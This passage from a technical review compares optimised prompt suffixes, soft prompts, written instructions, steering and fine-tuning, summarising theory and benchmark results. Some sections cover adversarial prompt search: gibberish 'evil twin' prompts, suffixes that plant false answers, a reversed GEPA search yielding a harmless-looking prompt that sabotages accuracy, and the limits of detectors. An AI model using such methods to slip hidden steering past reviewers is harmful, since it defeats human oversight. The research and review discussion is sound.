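Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derive this result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and confirm it on the first layer of LLaMA. There, a trained prefix left the relative attention among the input tokens unchanged and pushed the output in a constant direction.

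### Several added tokens

With several added tokens, the output is

$$o' = \Big(1-\sum_a \lambda_a\Big)\,o + \sum_a \lambda_a v_a$$

Adding more tokens still doesn't change the proportions of attention among the existing tokens. But different queries can attend to different added tokens, so the push can vary with the input. Twelve added tokens allow pushes in up to twelve independent directions.

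In practice, trained prefixes may use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention over the prefix positions was nearly the same for every input they examined. They suspect that the cause is a conflict between attracting attention and setting the direction of the output, which *PrefixMemory-Tuning* also describes.

### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested whether the restriction matters by training very small transformers on sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7. One model learned only to sort them in ascending order. The others learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two. The inputs didn't indicate which task to do. They then trained either a prefix or a weight change for a chosen task.

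| Model | Task to learn afterwards | With a prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, ascending only | Sort in descending order | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| 1 layer, four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | "high" |
| 40 layers, four tasks | Sort in ascending order, then add one | 93% | not reported |
| 40 layers, four tasks | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% | not reported |
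| 4 layers, four tasks | Count how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

The first row is the case the algebra describes. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't make it attend to the largest first. Full fine-tuning reversed this, but the model could then no longer sort in ascending order.

In the second row, a prefix elicits an ability the model already has. Without a prefix, the model got each task right about a quarter of the time, because it had to guess which task was wanted. Four attention heads had specialised in the skills the tasks need. The prefix added a constant offset that moved the activations at the last input digit into a separate cluster for each task, which probably determines which answer the feed-forward block produces. A prefix can also combine two learned skills, as the third row shows.

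The prefix also failed on a counting task, which replaces each number in a sequence with the number of times it appears, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer with two layers and two heads can do this perfectly. LoRA did better than the prefix with exactly as many trained parameters, so the prefix's size doesn't explain its failure.

However, this LoRA update changed only the feed-forward blocks, not the query and key matrices, so it couldn't directly change the rule each head uses to divide its attention. The model still learned to count, presumably because the later heads received different inputs. The fixed ratio within a head therefore can't fully explain why the prefix failed, and the fourth premise must account for much of the failure.

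The models are also tiny, and the descending-order test used a prefix of only one position. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the April 2024 version replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

### What reaches the later layers

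The output of one layer is the input of the next, so a constant push in the first layer can change the attention in the second. For a suffix, the calculation is short because the document's own activations don't change. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at a position in the answer, $t_j$ its output at document token $j$, and $H$ the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key weights. Leaving out the feed-forward blocks and a constant factor, the second layer's score for token $j$ becomes

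$$(1-\lambda)\,t_i^\top H\, t_j + \lambda\, v_a^\top H\, t_j$$

The second term gives each document token a bonus or penalty that depends on the token's content, so it can change the ratio. With the same score gap of 1.39 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first term contributes a gap of 0.69 in favour of the first token. If the second term favours the other token by 2.08, the ratio changes from 4:1 to 1:4.

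So the restriction doesn't simply carry through to deeper layers, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. They work out the equivalent formula for a prefix, which also changes the document's activations, and conclude that even then, each new term depends on one existing token at a time, and only a weight change can alter $H$, the rule for matching a query with a key.

Counting is one task where this limit could matter. To count a digit, the model has to find the other copies of it, so a bonus for every 3 in the sequence helps when the current digit is 3 but hurts when it is 0. However, a large language model has probably learned many matching rules in training, including one for finding repeated words. If so, the added tokens only need to activate the right rule.

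A suffix can also get around the restriction in a way that a prefix cannot. Suffix tokens come after the document, so they can attend to it, and each has its own query. If the answer position divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens, a suffix token might divide its attention between them 0.2 to 0.8. The answer position can then copy the result from the suffix token in the next layer. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) proves a similar result for a one-layer model, in which a trained prompt learns to attend to the few relevant tokens in a text.

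For this reason, Petrov and colleagues limit their claim to trained vectors that stay fixed at every layer, including those placed after the input. The claim does not necessarily cover a suffix made of real tokens or of vectors at the input layer. They call it an open question whether such a suffix can do more than a prefix.

### Models that a prompt can turn into anything

Some mathematical results seem to contradict this argument. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, proves that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. For functions that map one sequence to another, a number of layers proportional to the sequence length is enough. The paper also bounds the prefix length needed for a given precision. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable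 function given the right prompt.

These proofs show that at least one set of weights has a prompt for every function, but not that all sets of weights do. Similarly, a computer with a Python interpreter can carry out any computation given the right text, but only because people built it to run programs.

A simpler construction by Petrov and colleagues shows how such weights can work. Suppose the user types one digit and the model replies with one digit. There are $10^{10}$ possible rules for replying. One added token from a ten-digit vocabulary can select at most ten of them, but with the right weights, one trained vector can select any of them. The vector lists the ten replies, and the weights look up the entry for the user's digit. This doesn't require a new attention pattern, so the proof is compatible with the fixed ratio.

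A model's design also affects how long the prompt must be. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the bound on the number of prompt tokens by putting a special activation function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer.

Nothing guarantees that training will produce weights like these, as Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out. They therefore prove a result for a one-layer network with random weights. Each added vector stores one example, which consists of an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$. By solving a set of linear equations, they choose the vectors so that a new input $x$ attends most to the examples nearest to it. The output is then close to a weighted average of the stored answers:

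$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. The construction also makes the input's attention to itself negligible. In the notation used above, the total share $\lambda$ of the added vectors is close to 1, so almost nothing of the old output remains and its fixed proportions don't matter.

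This removes the assumption about special weights, but the prompt can become very long. With $n$ added vectors, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ measures the function's smoothness and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 10$, halving the bound requires 64 times as many vectors. The network also takes a single point and returns a single number, which is far from a language model writing text. The prompt is a table of answers, so whoever builds it must already have them.

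### How much a short text can hold

An optimised suffix consists of real tokens, which can carry much less information than free vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $2^{339}$ possible 20-token suffixes. A set of 350 unrelated yes-or-no questions has $2^{350}$ possible answer keys, so fewer than one key in a thousand can have a suffix that makes a frozen model produce it, however capable the model is. This limit applies only to arbitrary answers. A short suffix such as "Answer in German" can specify a behaviour for every prompt because the model can already write German.

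In December 2025, the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* listed the power of prompting over discrete functions as unexplored. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since proved several limits for prompts made of real tokens in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. One limit is that, for certain sets of questions, no standard transformer, whatever its weights, can give every possible set of answers at a chosen level of loss, even if the prompt length can grow polynomially with the answer length. Long answers take a long prompt to specify, but the model's outputs for different questions become more alike as the prompt grows.

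This doesn't conflict with the universality proofs, as Yu and colleagues explain, because those proofs use either free vectors or specially constructed transformers.

A second theorem is that a prompt hardly changes an answer's average loss per token if the answer is much longer than the prompt. A 20-token suffix can still turn a long reply into German, because once the reply has begun in German, its later tokens have a low loss even without the suffix. But a suffix that short can't specify arbitrary content hundreds of words later.

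The third limit is that, if the prompt is long enough, the model gives the same answer to any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. The theorem gives no practical figure for "long enough". Models can answer different questions about a 100,000-token report, so the threshold must often be higher than that.

One advantage of a short suffix is that it holds too little information to memorise many training examples. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for reliable results on new prompts grows in proportion to the length of the optimised prompt. Their guarantee is very conservative. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 128,000, it requires about 199,000 examples to ensure with 95% confidence that the success rate on new prompts is within 10 percentage points of the rate in training. By comparison, the universal suffixes of Dinh Ho and colleagues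 worked on most unseen passages after training on 20 passages.

They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A search may therefore fail even when a good suffix exists.

### Which words a short prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how far short prompts can steer Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, picked a target token to follow each one, and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the snippet, would make the target the model's top prediction. For prompts of four tokens or more, they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

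| Target | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next | at least 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next words | at least 85% on all three models |
| A word from a random place in the model's ranking | 46% on Falcon 7B |

Some of the words that the model had ranked as least likely became its top prediction with four or fewer added tokens. Among the random targets that the search reached, unlikely words did not need longer prompts than likely ones. A low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce an output.

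The search may have missed prompts that work for the other 54% of random targets, so its failures there don't prove that a limit exists. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer. If the output from the existing text points too far away from the desired output, no prompt of $k$ tokens whose vectors stay below a fixed length can correct it. The upper bound on the error that such a prompt can correct grows in proportion to $k$.

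We can learn little from these results about whether a suffix can give a model new abilities. Every model can already print any word in its vocabulary, and someone had to choose a new target for each snippet before the search could run. A prompt that makes a model print "56" after "7 × 8 =" hasn't taught it multiplication. To show a new skill, one prompt would have to produce the right answers to questions that its designer never saw. This can fail even within a single topic. Llama's suffixes, each optimized for one question, worked on only 16% of related questions.

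### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit without the attention formula. They treat a well-trained model as a Bayesian predictor. The model is trained on many tasks, and it uses the text so far to estimate how probable each task is. Its prediction is an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by those probabilities. Under this view, a prompt is extra evidence about the task.

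Their experiments use coin flips, where the ideal answer is easy to calculate. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the ideal prediction for such coins is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the model should predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives a prediction of exactly 0.2, and a few more flips will hardly change it. Six flips can't give 0.2, because one head gives 0.25 and none gives 0.125. In the experiments, no six-flip text prompt reached the ideal performance, but a soft prompt of six trained vectors did.

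A mixture of two coins is much harder. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and the model isn't told which one it will get. After four heads in a row, it should assign almost all the probability to the second coin and predict heads with probability 0.80. If the trained network follows the formula, it instead predicts 0.83 without a prompt, or 0.67 after a prompt of three heads and three tails. Other prompts change the prediction, but none produces the right distribution over the coin's chance of heads, because that distribution has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and any sequence of flips leaves this model with only one.

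None of the prompts reached the ideal on the mixture. Soft prompts improved on the untuned model but fell short, and lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors didn't help. Full fine-tuning succeeded, and so did LoRA on the transformer. Both coins had been in the training range, so a prompt can fail even when the parts of a task are familiar. The other case in which a prompt can fail, according to Genewein and colleagues, is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

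Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights, and the result counts against the rule that a suffix can only draw out abilities the model already has. On the same two-coin mixture, the prompted network's predictions were close to ideal for the 50 flips that the tuning covered, then quickly got worse. The network had no learned ability to draw out, so the tuned vectors must have used whatever computations the random weights happened to perform. Soft prompts can evidently do more than present evidence about a task. The theory applies most directly to real tokens, and Genewein and colleagues say that the limits of soft prompts are unclear.

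### A new fact and a new language

Suppose a museum changed its opening hours last week. The model's weights can't contain the new hours, but the model can answer a visitor's question if the prompt includes the sentence "The museum now closes at six on Thursdays." The prompt supplies the information, and the model uses its existing ability to read a sentence and answer from it. Without the sentence, it can't give the new hours. An optimised suffix usually contributes even less than that sentence does. When Dinh Ho and colleagues deleted the passage and kept the suffix, the models gave the planted answer at most 5% of the time.

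Translating into a language absent from training is a harder case because it needs both information and skill. Petrov and colleagues predict, but did not test, that a model will probably fail at this even if the prompt contains many translated sentences.

The Kalamang Cartridge of Eyuboglu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the prediction, though the training data may have included some Kalamang. The model clearly used information from the textbook, but it may only have needed to apply explanations of words and grammar, a skill it had already practised on other languages. A better overlap score also doesn't mean the translations were good.

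Success after fine-tuning wouldn't show whether the skill was new either, because changing the weights can draw out existing abilities, as the 196-parameter LoRA update for mathematics suggests. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to say what counts as new for a large model, since nobody knows exactly which tasks its training data covered.

A suffix of twenty tokens has room for perhaps five word pairs, which is far too few to teach the model a language.

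## Optimised suffixes and written instructions

If an optimised suffix mostly elicits what a model can already do, a plain sentence may work just as well. For example, a user can write "Answer in German" without computing any gradients. An optimised suffix is worth using only if it outperforms the best sentence someone could find with similar effort, and by enough to justify using unreadable text.

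### A fair test of a suffix against a sentence

In a fair comparison, both texts occupy the same position in the prompt. Both also get the same training prompts and the same number of model runs, and the researchers choose the final suffix and the final wording without looking at the test prompts. If $\hat{s}$ is the suffix chosen this way, $\hat{w}$ the wording and $R_{\text{test}}$ the success rate on unseen prompts, the suffix's advantage is

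$$\Delta = R_{\text{test}}(\hat{s}) - R_{\text{test}}(\hat{w})$$

The closest existing test, by Dinh Ho and colleagues, falls short of this because they used the test items to pick the best of their ten phrasings. If ten wordings each work 70% of the time, the best of them will score about 77% on 100 test items by luck alone, assuming independent errors. This favours the written instructions, but the difference in search budget favours the suffix far more, because a universal search takes millions of evaluations and they tried only ten phrasings. We don't know what the best of several thousand English sentences would have scored.

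### Prompting as a baseline: AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares written prompts with fine-tuning and activation steering. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. The paper tests the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using two sets of 500 concepts for each model.

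For the prompting method, a language model wrote one prompt per concept to go before the user's request. The trained methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept, half of them answers in which GPT-4o mini had included the concept. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the request scores zero.

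Steering methods also require choosing a strength. Wu and colleagues chose it by trying 14 values on half of the test requests for each concept, then reported the score on the other half, so they did not tune the strength on the requests they scored. The scores below are averages over the two sets of concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (small trained edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
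| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts per set) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering vector from average differences | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompt ties with the best trained method on the smaller model and clearly beats it on the larger one, presumably because larger models follow instructions better. The prompt required no training examples or search over wordings.

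The fine-tuning results might improve with more or better data. The Gemma models were fine-tuned on answers that GPT-4o mini wrote when instructed to include the concept. Many of the concepts are also about particular words rather than broader ideas, which may suit some methods better than others.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defends steering with sparse autoencoders, the method at the bottom of the table. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. When Jørgensen and Hansen used supervised data to select and label the features, steering came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. That is a big improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below the written prompt on the 9-billion-parameter model.

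AxBench doesn't include a searched suffix, but its results matter for suffixes that imitate steering vectors, because Akar also built the German vectors from average differences. A suffix that copied such a vector perfectly would have the same weaknesses. German may be an unusually easy case, since the vector worked on 90% of prompts.

### Improving a prompt in plain language: GEPA

A written prompt can also go through a long search without turning into gibberish. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use a language model to rewrite prompts after reading about their failures. The method needs no gradients or access to weights, and it works on systems that use several prompts. It repeats these steps:

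1. Pick a set of prompts from a pool, which at first contains only the original.
2. Run the system on a few training problems. Record its reasoning, its score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to revise one of the prompts.
4. Run the revised version on the same problems. If the score improves, test it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

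Step 1 chooses among versions that have the top score on at least one validation problem, and favours those that lead on many, which keeps different strategies in use. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the version with the best average. Like that simpler method, the usual suffix search keeps only one candidate at each step.

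Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, starting from Qwen3 8B in both cases. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that updates a model's weights, here through LoRA, using the scores of the model's attempts.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
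| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO ran the system 24,000 times per task, compared with an average of 3,936 for GEPA. GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks, although its lead on LiveBench-Math was tiny.

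GEPA's results against GRPO do not show that rewording generally beats training. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that it needed more runs or better settings. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work often uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs. GEPA also received written explanations of what had gone wrong, while GRPO received only a number. Some of the original prompts were also very bare, and the one for the second search in HotpotQA only named the input and output fields. GEPA rewrote it to explain that the first search has usually covered one part of the question, so the new query should target what is missing. Such an instruction changes how the whole system works and would not fit in a 20-token suffix.

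Prompts found this way also work on other models. When GEPA optimised prompts directly for GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, its average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the same average to 62.0, about three-quarters of the gain. But plain language doesn't guarantee an improvement. A GEPA variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search reduced Qwen's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2.

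### Gibberish against a paraphrase

AxBench and GEPA show that a sentence is a strong competitor, but neither compares it with a discrete token search. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, come closer. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna 7B write 100 answers, $d_1$ to $d_{100}$, to each one. They then searched for a different prompt $p$ that makes those answers as likely as possible:

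$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

This is equivalent to minimising the estimated KL divergence between the model's answers to the original prompt and to the new one. GPT-4 also received the 100 answers and generated a prompt that might have produced them.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. The search result looks worse, but it keeps "ways", which GPT-4's question leaves out.

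The search beat GPT-4's guess on 92% of the prompts when it started from that guess, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The best results therefore came from starting with a good sentence, which the search then garbled.

This isn't a fair test by the definition above, because GPT-4 made one guess while the search tried thousands of candidates against the same measure used for grading. The original prompt is also readable and has a divergence of zero in every case. The experiment shows that gibberish can match a prompt's effect more closely than a quick paraphrase does, but it doesn't show that gibberish works better than careful English.

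A searched string is therefore practical in only a few situations. It makes most sense when someone has the model's weights, plans to keep using the same version, and has already tried many wordings without success. The best example so far is Mistral's failure to follow documents that contradict its learned knowledge, where the universal suffix clearly beat the best of the ten phrasings tested. A search could also help when the goal is easy to score but hard to put into words. In other cases, a written instruction is the sensible place to start. A single unsearched system prompt beat SelfControl on all five emotions. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) calls the old aim of replacing hand-written prompts with searched ones "somewhat obsolete", because models now respond so much better to ordinary language.

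### Which tokens matter

Searched prompts are less opaque than they look. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for 10-token prompts that make Pythia 6.9B, a model without chat training, produce a chosen continuation exactly. They then analysed 208 successful prompts.

Tokens were deleted from each prompt one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some tokens are probably just filler.

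The program could almost never delete the last token, however, and that token often leads naturally into the continuation. One prompt is a jumble about autoimmune disease and antibodies that ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." Across the whole set, the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first was about as common in the training data as pairs in ordinary text, while most of the pairs inside the prompts never occurred there.

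Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these substitutes tended to have related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. These tokens act as fillers. The prompt needs some token in their place, but its meaning hardly matters.

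In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report a similar pattern across a wider range of models. They deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's answers changed. One token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was most often a punctuation mark. Prompts found by search also contained more words that are rare in the training data.

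Ordinary prompts share some of these features. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. This suggests that the search exploits the way models process all text rather than a special weakness.

### Whether word order matters

Shuffling the tokens of a searched prompt almost always destroyed its effect in tests on Pythia 6.9B. The shuffled prompts had an average BLEU score of 0.03, or 0.06 when the last token stayed in place, where 1 is a perfect match with the original continuation. The effect therefore depends on the order of the tokens as well as on which tokens are present. Natural prompts scored 0.02 after shuffling, so they were at least as sensitive to order.

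Melamed and colleagues (2023) measured how much shuffling a prompt changes the probabilities of the model's answers. Whether natural or searched prompts were more sensitive depended on the model. On the Pythia models, natural prompts were more sensitive in nearly every pair. On Mistral 7B, searched prompts were more sensitive in three-quarters of the pairs, and on Vicuna 7B there was no clear difference.

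Testing whole passages gives a better idea of how much meaning survives in unreadable text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for unreadable versions of short passages that two 7-billion-parameter models could still translate back. They then gave these versions to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in ordinary language.

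| Version of the text | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, symbols inserted | 54% | 27% |
| Searched unreadable version | 80% | 54% |

Shuffled words alone are enough for about half of the factual questions. The search adds another 26 or 27 points, and the extra information can't be a quirk of one model, because these models weren't used in the search. More of the content is lost in the arithmetic problems, where it matters which number goes with which object.

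### Whether a readable version keeps the effect

Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their 2023 search. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens, but in 70% of comparisons they matched the original prompt's effect less well than the unpenalised prompts did. They still beat GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time. Limiting the search to tokens found in ordinary English, which removed about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, made no reliable difference, so the foreign fragments and odd symbols don't seem to be necessary.

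More normal-looking text can therefore keep most of the effect. Akar's midway rewrites even raised success on new prompts, but if they worked by turning the suffix into an ordinary instruction, the user could have written that instruction without using gradients.

### What a reviewer can check

Before a company deploys an AI system, someone may have to approve the text in its prompts. A reviewer who reads "Answer only from the attached document" can see what the author wanted and think about where the instruction might go wrong. If the text is an optimised suffix made of fragments, the reviewer can't see its purpose or tell from reading it whether it does what its author claims, or whether it also does something else on certain inputs.

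Readable text can mislead too. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for a prompt that lowers a model's score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt combines formatting instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably find this prompt odd but harmless.

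Automatic detection can help with only part of the problem. In 2025, Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers that separate searched prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using just a few of the model's activations. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so they might miss some kinds of gibberish. A detector also can't distinguish a helpful suffix from a harmful one, so a platform that blocks improbable text would also block a suffix that makes a model follow a document.

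The effect may also disappear when the model changes. The prompts that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna 7B in 2023 transferred fairly well to Gemini Pro and GPT-4, where GPT-4 as judge gave the replies its top mark 75% and 62% of the time, but less well to Claude 3 Haiku, at 36%. The search had started from GPT-4's readable guesses and the prompts often kept the important words, which probably helped. Akar's German suffixes transferred just as unevenly to related models. The effect of an instruction's wording also depends on the model, as the changing ranks of the ten phrasings showed. But anyone can revise an instruction through a chat window, while renewing a suffix takes another search with access to the new model's gradients.

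Reviewers who can't interpret an optimised suffix by reading it can instead test how it changes the model's behaviour. Companies already accept fine-tuned models, although nobody can read the millions of trained numbers in a typical LoRA update. A 20-token suffix is much easier to examine, because a reviewer can delete one token at a time or run the same questions with and without the suffix.

This is a good answer to someone who prefers fine-tuning for its transparency, but a less convincing reason to choose a suffix over a sentence, because a sentence can go through the same tests and also helps the reviewer decide what to test. If 300 test prompts produce no failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for prompts like those 300. The suffixes of Dinh Ho and colleagues, for example, often made Llama repeat a false claim from an irrelevant passage,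 a failure that a test set without such passages would miss. A reviewer who reads "Only use the context to answer" can guess that irrelevant passages might be a problem, whereas one looking at gibberish has to think of that test unaided.

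## Cost, side effects and permanence compared with fine-tuning

A score of a model's answers can guide steering or produce training data for fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues tried both in 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used SelfControl to edit the model's activations as it answered, and separately fine-tuned the model on pairs of answers that SelfControl had generated. GPT-4 compared the new answers with the original model's, using 250 prompts about helpfulness and 250 about harmlessness.

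They fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from two answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The bracket starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47.

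| Preferred to the original model's answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfControl steering | 53.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| DPO on pairs from SelfControl | 56.8% | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| DPO on pairs from ordinary prompting | 60.4% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With 500 comparisons, 58.6% is about four standard errors above 50%, so the fine-tuning did improve the answers. Its lead over steering is about two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Fine-tuning probably did better because each SelfControl edit depends on one answer and can go wrong, while DPO averages over many pairs, so small consistent differences add up and errors partly cancel. The steering may also have been weaker than usual, because Cai and colleagues seem to have edited only the embeddings in this test.

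The last row weakens the case for using gradients at all, because pairs generated by ordinary prompting worked just as well as pairs from SelfControl. The comparison also covers only one model from 2023 and doesn't measure what else the fine-tuning changed.

### GrAInS against LoRA

Some newer comparisons favour steering. One of the most detailed is by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their method uses gradients to find the input tokens that matter most, then builds a steering vector from them:

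1. Take a prompt with a good answer and a bad one, and compute $f(x) = \log p(y_{\text{good}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)$.
2. Estimate how much each token contributes to $f$.
3. Mask the three tokens that most favour the good answer, and record how the activation at the last token changes in each layer. Do the same for the three that most favour the bad answer.
4. Repeat this for 50 examples, find the main direction of each set of changes, and subtract the "bad" direction from the "good" one to get a vector $v$ for each layer.

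Step 2 uses Integrated Gradients. If $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $\tilde{x}$ is a neutral input, the token's contribution is

$$a_j = (x_j - \tilde{x}_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

The program approximates the integral with five gradients, taken at points between the neutral input and the real one. A single gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is already confident, even for an important token.

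When the model answers, the program adds $v$ at every layer and token, then rescales the result to its original length:

$$\tilde{h} = (h + \lambda v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + \lambda v\rVert}$$

The table shows average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests (truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a supplied text) and accuracy on MMLU exam questions. CAA is a steering vector computed from average differences, without gradients.

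| Method | Three tests, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | Three tests, Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 51.1% | 69.3% | 55.5% | 74.6% |
| LoRA | 56.5% | 67.7% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| CAA | 57.6% | 51.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% |
| GrAInS | 59.8% | 69.2% | 62.3% | 74.3% |

GrAInS performs best on the target tests and barely changes MMLU. The gradients contribute much of the improvement, unlike in SelfControl's toxicity test. Choosing the masked tokens at random cut the average gain on Llama from 9.7 points to 2.7, and using a single ordinary gradient cut it to 5.3. A vector built from a toxicity dataset also lowered Qwen's toxicity score on a different dataset from 4.18 to 1.15, compared with 2.89 for CAA.

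The LoRA baseline looks weak, though. Nguyen and colleagues trained it for "10 iterations" at a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the default in the benchmark by Belanec and colleagues. If an iteration is one update, the weights would hardly have changed. But an iteration may be a pass over the training data, since they report that LoRA took 30 minutes or more. Either way, they tuned the settings of the steering methods on held-out data but report only one configuration for LoRA. The main comparisons also leave out written instructions, so we can't tell whether a prompt such as "Answer truthfully" would have done as well.

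LoRA is still slightly ahead on faithfulness with Qwen (64.96% against 64.77%) and on reducing false descriptions of images with a vision version of Qwen. On LLaVA, another vision model, GrAInS lost 0.9 points of general ability and LoRA lost 1.3, a much smaller gap than on the text models.

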